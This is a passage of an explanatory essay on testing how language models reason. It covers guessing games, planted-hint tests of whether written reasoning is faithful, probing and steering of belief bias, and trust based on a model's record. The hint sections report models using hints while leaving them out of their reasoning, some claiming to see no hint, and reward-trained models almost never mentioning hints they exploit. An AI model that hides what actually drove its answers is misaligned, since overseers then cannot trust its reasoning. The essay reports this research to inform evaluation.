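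Revealed-preference tests are another way to avoid choosing a moral theory. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes one for people. Each participant faced 21 scenarios and picked the solution that felt most right from a range of compromises between conflicting values. As with the shopper, the researchers counted contradictions between choices, up to a possible 152 per participant. The same scenarios would show whether a model has stable moral priorities, whatever they are, without requiring a "yes" or "no" answer.

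### Guessing what other people will guess

In the tests described so far, the right choice depends only on the chooser's values and the facts. In a game, it also depends on what the other players do, and the textbook answer can be a bad choice.

In the guessing game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. If everyone picks 33, 22 is better, and if everyone picks 22, 15 is better. This reasoning continues down to 0, which game theorists call the equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing their number if everyone else picks 0.

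But most people stop reasoning after a step or two. If the average guess is 33, the winning guess is 22. A player who picks 0 loses, even though 0 would be the right choice against perfectly logical opponents.

*Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study of this game by Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues. They recreated sixteen versions from earlier experiments with people and collected 50 answers to each from five models: Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models nearly always guessed lower than people had. When the target was two-thirds of the average, people's mean guess was 36.73, while the models' means ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. Among Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the smallest guessed about as high as people or higher, and the largest guessed close to 0.

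Alekseenko and colleagues describe the models as more strategic than people. Whether lower guesses are better depends on the opponents. In the version people played, the target was about 24.5, so a guess of 22 would have been very close and a guess of 3 would have been far off. When the target was half the average, people averaged about 27, so the target was about 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4's mean guess was 12.72 and Llama 4 Maverick's was 2.00. Llama was the more rational of the two if judged by distance from 0, but Claude's guess would have done much better against those people. Llama's guess would have done better than Claude's if all the opponents had been copies of Llama.

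The game is also famous, so a model may pick a low number because its training data included the answer, 0. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did adjust to changes in the rules. They guessed much higher when the target depended on the highest guess instead of the average, as people do. They also guessed higher when the prompt told them to play as an angry person or as someone who reflects little. An evaluator could test whether a model is reasoning about its opponents by telling it in one run that the other players averaged 33 last time, and in another that they are all game theorists. If the model guesses the same number both times, it isn't using the information.

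Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue for a more general version of this point in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

With only two players, 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. If one player picks 30 and the other 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30, so the lower number wins. The lower number always wins with two players, so 0 can tie but never lose. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. The models picked low numbers in this version too, but Alekseenko and colleagues found no case where a model correctly explained in its written reasoning why 0 can't lose. Most people in the original two-player experiment missed it as well. However, a model may have used the idea without explaining it.

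## Examining the process behind the answers

In the two-player guessing game, a model that picks 0 may have worked out that the lower number always wins. It may instead have learned that 0 is the textbook answer, or it may just favour low numbers in games like this. The answer is right in all three cases, but each process would fail on different problems. Evaluators can alter the puzzle to help tell these processes apart using only the model's answers. They can also examine the process more directly, by studying the reasoning a model writes before its answer or by measuring and changing the activity inside its network.

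### Planting a hint

Experimenters can test whether a model's written reasoning is an accurate record of how it reached its answer. They first ask a multiple-choice question, and the model picks, say, B. They then ask it again with an added hint, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model now picks C, the hint probably caused the switch, so an accurate record would include it.

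Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they showed the models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their written explanations gave other reasons. The planted biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and only one of the 426 explanations the team reviewed mentioned the bias.

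Those models had not been specially trained to reason. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the written reasoning openly relied on the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on model size; two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

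A second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent only the unclear cases to three other language models. The table compares the two methods. Each hint had 5,976 runs.

| What the hint said | Switches to the hinted answer | Hint acknowledged, according to Claude | Hint acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
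| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, meaning the first two hints. That conclusion depends on the scoring method, because the professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The methods count different things. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to C, a phrase search counts the mention, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. For the professor hint, Young reports agreement between the methods (kappa) as low as 0.06, barely better than chance. Nobody labelled a sample by hand, so there is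 no independent check on which method is more accurate.

The hint may also not have caused every switch, since models sometimes change their answers between runs anyway. A sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the first position without adding any text, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It produced only 186 switches. If each of the other hints also had 186 accidental switches, these would make up 29% of the switches in the table's first row but only 6% in its last. Excluding them would raise Claude's figures for those rows to about 50% and 84%, assuming Claude didn't count any accidental switch as relying on the hint. An evaluator can measure accidental switching properly by asking each question several times without a hint.

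These rates are for the reasoning, which many users never read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the final answer didn't. Both did in 32.4%, so someone who saw only the answer would learn of the hint about a third of the time. Young describes this gap as models suppressing what they recognise. A more ordinary explanation for at least part of it is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of just "C" includes no reasons.

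### People also misreport their reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know why they did something. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied it had any effect.

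Nisbett and Wilson also described a 1931 experiment that used something like a planted hint. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and many found the solution within a minute. When asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "it just dawned on me". Slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning.

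Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in such situations work out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would, and sincerely report it. Models can look very similar. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one. But the results for people and models agree only in direction. The tasks were very different, so the closeness of Maier's third to Anthropic's 25% and 39% is a coincidence. A model could also produce plausible reasons simply because it learned from people's explanations.

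The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the text can help cause the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does by editing the reasoning. Suppose a model works out 7 × 8 + 4, and the experimenter changes its "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 54" before letting it continue. If it finishes with 58, it used the written step. If it finishes with 60, it either computed the answer some other way or noticed the mistake, and the evaluator has to read the continuation to see which. Lanham's team also cut reasoning short and paraphrased it, and found that how much the answers depended on the text varied greatly between tasks.

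A model's written reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. Bowen Baker and colleagues argue that it can help people catch misbehaviour even if it doesn't reflect everything the network computes. For example, if a model writes that it is copying an answer key, an evaluator has good reason to investigate.

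The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence, and models omit some kinds of hints more than others. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An evaluator checking whether a model solved a puzzle or copied the solution would mostly be looking for the helpful kind. Similarly, when Anthropic trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

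### How the reasoning is organised

Another approach is to identify the kinds of steps the reasoning contains, rather than check whether it mentions a particular influence. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including breaking a problem into parts, checking a step, working backwards from the goal and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. They used a language model to mark where each element appeared in the written reasoning of models and in transcripts of people thinking aloud.

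The first version of the study, from November 2025, covered 171,485 records from 17 models and 54 from people. It concluded that people organise ideas in hierarchies and monitor their own progress, while models mostly proceed one step at a time. One example is the classic puzzle of whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. They can't, because the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one black square and one white. One person explained this in 166 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 took 7,632 and recounted the colours of the diagonal.

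A revised version has 192,212 records from 18 models and 1,346 from people. In the first version, abstraction was strongly present in 54% of human records and 36% of model records. The revised version scores each element from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) and adjusts for length. On this scale, people average 0.49 for abstraction and models 0.79. Models now score higher on nearly every element, but awareness of context and awareness of one's own abilities appear more often in people's reasoning.

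The larger sample also made it possible to compare right and wrong answers.

| Average score, 0 to 2 | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluating progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

People's reasoning tends to become visibly incoherent when they make mistakes. A model's incorrect reasoning reads almost as well as its correct reasoning, perhaps because pretraining teaches models to produce coherent text. This makes it harder to catch mistakes by reading a model's reasoning and judging whether it makes sense. A lack of checking seems to be a better warning sign, though it may not cause the mistakes, since some problems could be both harder to solve and harder to check.

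The table also helps explain the overall gap between people and models. Kargupta and colleagues' averages over all records imply that about 38% of the people's answers were right, compared with about 79% of the models'. Over all records, models average 1.90 for logical coherence and people 1.32, a gap of 0.58, but among right answers the gap is only 0.13. Much of the overall gap therefore reflects the models' higher share of right answers.

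On problems without a fixed method, such as designing a health policy or resolving a dilemma, people paid slightly more attention to their goals and their own limits than on well-defined problems, and checked their reasoning about as much. Models did less of all three. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that the models learned to check their work through training on problems with verifiable answers, so they check less when there is nothing to recompute.

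The first version of the study reported that prompting models to follow the patterns found in successful reasoning raised performance by up to 60% on complex problems. If so, the models could use those patterns but often didn't unless prompted. For questions without a verifiable answer, however, the study's language-model judge compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so "success" partly means resembling Claude. The human transcripts are also incomplete, because people thinking aloud leave out steps they have practised so often that they no longer notice them. Counting the steps in a text also doesn't show whether they affected the answer, since a model can write "let me check" without the check changing anything.

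### Finding and changing a bias inside the network

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. At each layer, this activity is a list of thousands of numbers. A probe can detect whether these numbers contain a piece of information, such as whether a noun is plural, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test that by changing the numbers, which is called steering, and checking whether the answer changes.

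For example, suppose a toy network's activity consists of only two numbers, which average (6, 5) when it is about to call an argument valid and (2, 2) when it is about to call one invalid. The difference, (4, 3), is the direction from "invalid" to "valid". If steering works, adding (4, 3) to the activity should turn an "invalid" verdict into "valid".

Suppose the same calculation for believable and unbelievable statements gives (5, 0). A measure called cosine similarity shows how closely the two directions agree. Multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the product of the two lengths, which are both 5 here:

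(4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.8

A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. With a similarity of 0.8, shifting the network towards "believable" also shifts it most of the way towards "valid", so it might accept the argument about roses just because roses really are flowers.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) looked for this overlap in ten open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The study used 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, with and without written reasoning.

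| Kind of argument | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100% |

Without reasoning, believability changed how often the model accepted an argument by about 35 percentage points. With reasoning, the effect fell to about 10 points. For people, it averaged about 47 points in the experiments by Evans and colleagues, which used different arguments.

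In the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues present in detail, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the directions for validity and believability overlapped, with a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. For comparison, they also found directions for two other distinctions, harmless versus harmful requests and broader versus narrower categories. The similarity of these directions to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

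Steering along the believability direction in some late layers also changed many verdicts about validity, and steering along the validity direction changed verdicts about believability. Models in which the two directions were more similar tended to be more biased. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity went with a belief bias about 6 points larger.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They took the network's average activity while judging validity, subtracted its average activity while judging believability, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result at a single layer during the logic test. This was meant to push the network towards judging validity and away from judging whether the conclusion was true.

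| Model, without written reasoning | Belief bias before | Belief bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35 points | 7 points | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21 points | 4 points | 86.5% | 96.7% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the bias shrank by four-fifths while accuracy hardly changed, so the model's mistakes depended less on whether a conclusion was believable. Qwen3-14B's reported accuracy improved more, to 96.70%, but this may be a copying error, because the study gives exactly the same figure for that model with written reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues also highlight the layer where the method worked best, which may overstate how well it would work on new problems.

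Changing the model's internal activity changed its belief bias, which is better evidence about the cause of the bias than any count of wrong answers. The explanation is still incomplete, though. Written reasoning greatly reduced the bias without significantly changing the overlap between the directions, so the overlap can't be enough to produce the bias by itself. The measurements were also taken just before the model wrote "valid" or "true". Both are words of approval, and part of the overlap may reflect that instead of a confusion about logic. "Harmless" isn't a word of approval in quite the same way, so a better comparison would be an unrelated task with the labels "correct" and "incorrect", such as judging spelling.

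Researchers also don't know why the two directions overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most valid arguments in the training text have true premises, so the models are rarely trained on valid arguments for false conclusions. They didn't test this, but researchers could do so by training small models on text in which validity and truth are unrelated. Hofweber and colleagues similarly propose controlling the consistency of training text.

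### When a probe finds the wrong thing

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to a much wider set of biases, including anchoring, stereotyping and a preference for the first option in a list. They probed and steered two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

The first probe distinguished biased from unbiased conditions with more than 99% accuracy, but this was little evidence that it had detected bias. The unbiased prompts began with an instruction to think carefully and use only objective facts, and the probe had learned to detect that instruction. It worked even in early layers, where the network has done little processing of meaning.

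Huang and colleagues therefore gave both conditions an instruction of the same form. In one, for instance, they told the model that similar past cases "often provide reliable indicators" of future performance, and in the other that such cases don't reliably predict it. The new probes averaged 97.8%. But the prompts still differ in what they tell the model to do, so a probe that separates them may be detecting encouragement to use a shortcut, whether or not the model then makes a biased judgment. To find the bias itself, the evaluator could use one prompt that produces biased answers in some runs and unbiased answers in others, and train the probe to tell those runs apart.

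Steering reduced the share of biased responses by 26–32%, but the directions Huang and colleagues had learned did only 1.6% better than random ones. This weakens the evidence that they had found the right directions. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Perhaps almost any sufficiently strong steering disrupts the usual pattern of answers. In Qwen, the steering needed to reduce errors of judgment such as anchoring also lowered the model's scores on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19 percentage points, whereas Llama lost less than one point.

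A drop in bias after steering a model along a particular direction does not by itself show that the direction caused the drop. An evaluator should also test random directions of the same length and check that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

### Trusting a process because of its record

Given these difficulties, one might judge a system by its record instead of its inner workings. In *Grounds for trust*, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a version of this approach called computational reliabilism, a form of Goldman's process reliabilism. They name four sources of evidence that a computer process is reliable, none of which requires following every step of the computation: checks of the program and comparisons of its results with known cases, tests of whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions, the past successes and failures of similar methods,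 and expert judgment.

In 2021, Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medical AI. They think that explaining one algorithm with another doesn't settle whether to trust the first, because someone then has to justify trust in the second. In the hint tests, for example, evaluators used language models to judge whether other models' reasoning was faithful, and different judges gave different results. Durán and Jongsma also distinguish trusting a result from acting on it, since a doctor with good reason to believe a diagnosis still has to decide what is right for the patient.

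Medicine offers some support for this position. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked, and they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. The philosopher Alex John London made this comparison in 2019, arguing that in medicine, careful testing of accuracy often matters more than an explanation.

The most serious objection is that a record covers only the conditions that produced it. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that researchers had trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma *lowered* the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because the hospitals gave pneumonia patients with asthma intensive care. Suppose 5% of them died with that care and 20% would have died without it. A model that predicted 5% would be perfectly calibrated on past patients. But if a hospital used it to decide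 who could safely go home, patients with asthma would lose the intensive care that had kept their death rate at 5%.

A defender of computational reliabilism can reply that the hospital misread the record. The record supported predictions about patients who get the usual care. Choosing who gets care is a different use and needs its own validation, such as a trial. This reply is correct, and the same reasoning applies to GPT-6 Astra's scores on different harnesses.

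But the reply holds only if somebody notices the difference. A hospital can't run a trial for every way next year's patients may differ from last year's. In the pneumonia case, the researchers noticed because they had also trained a system that produced readable rules, and the rule about asthma was plainly dangerous. They couldn't read the neural network, but they had to suspect it had learned the same pattern from the same data.

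Knowledge of the process suggests which conditions to test, so it is useful even to someone who thinks only the record justifies trust. If belief bias comes from an overlap between validity and believability, for example, an evaluator should test a legal model on valid arguments for conclusions that most people would reject. The record is just as necessary for checking claims about the process. The first CogBias probe seemed to show clearly where the bias was, and only further tests showed that this result was wrong.

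### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't do most of this work on closed models. Probing and steering require access to a model's internal activity, so Huang and colleagues could test GPT-4o-mini's answers but not its network. They name GPT-4 and Claude as models on which their steering method can't be used.

Outsiders often can't read a model's written reasoning either. In the audio part of their study, Kargupta and colleagues left out commercial models such as Gemini and GPT-4 because these provide only summaries of their reasoning. Outsiders can still plant a hint and see whether the answer changes. But if the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether it was missing from the reasoning itself or only from the summary. Anthropic didn't have this problem when it tested its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

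Studying open models is only a partial substitute. When Huang and colleagues applied a probe trained on Llama to Qwen, or the reverse, its accuracy was 49.7%, no better than chance. The two models showed similar biases and responded to steering at similar rates, but their internal directions were almost unrelated. A finding about where a bias is represented in Qwen therefore can't be assumed to hold for GPT or Claude, even if they all give the same wrong answers.

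Outsiders then have to infer the process from behaviour, as psychologists do with people. For example, OpenAI could read GPT-5's full reasoning in the election study to see whether it got Trump's chances by subtracting Biden's from 100. Anyone else would have to remove the earlier answer from the prompt and see whether the two numbers still added up to 100.
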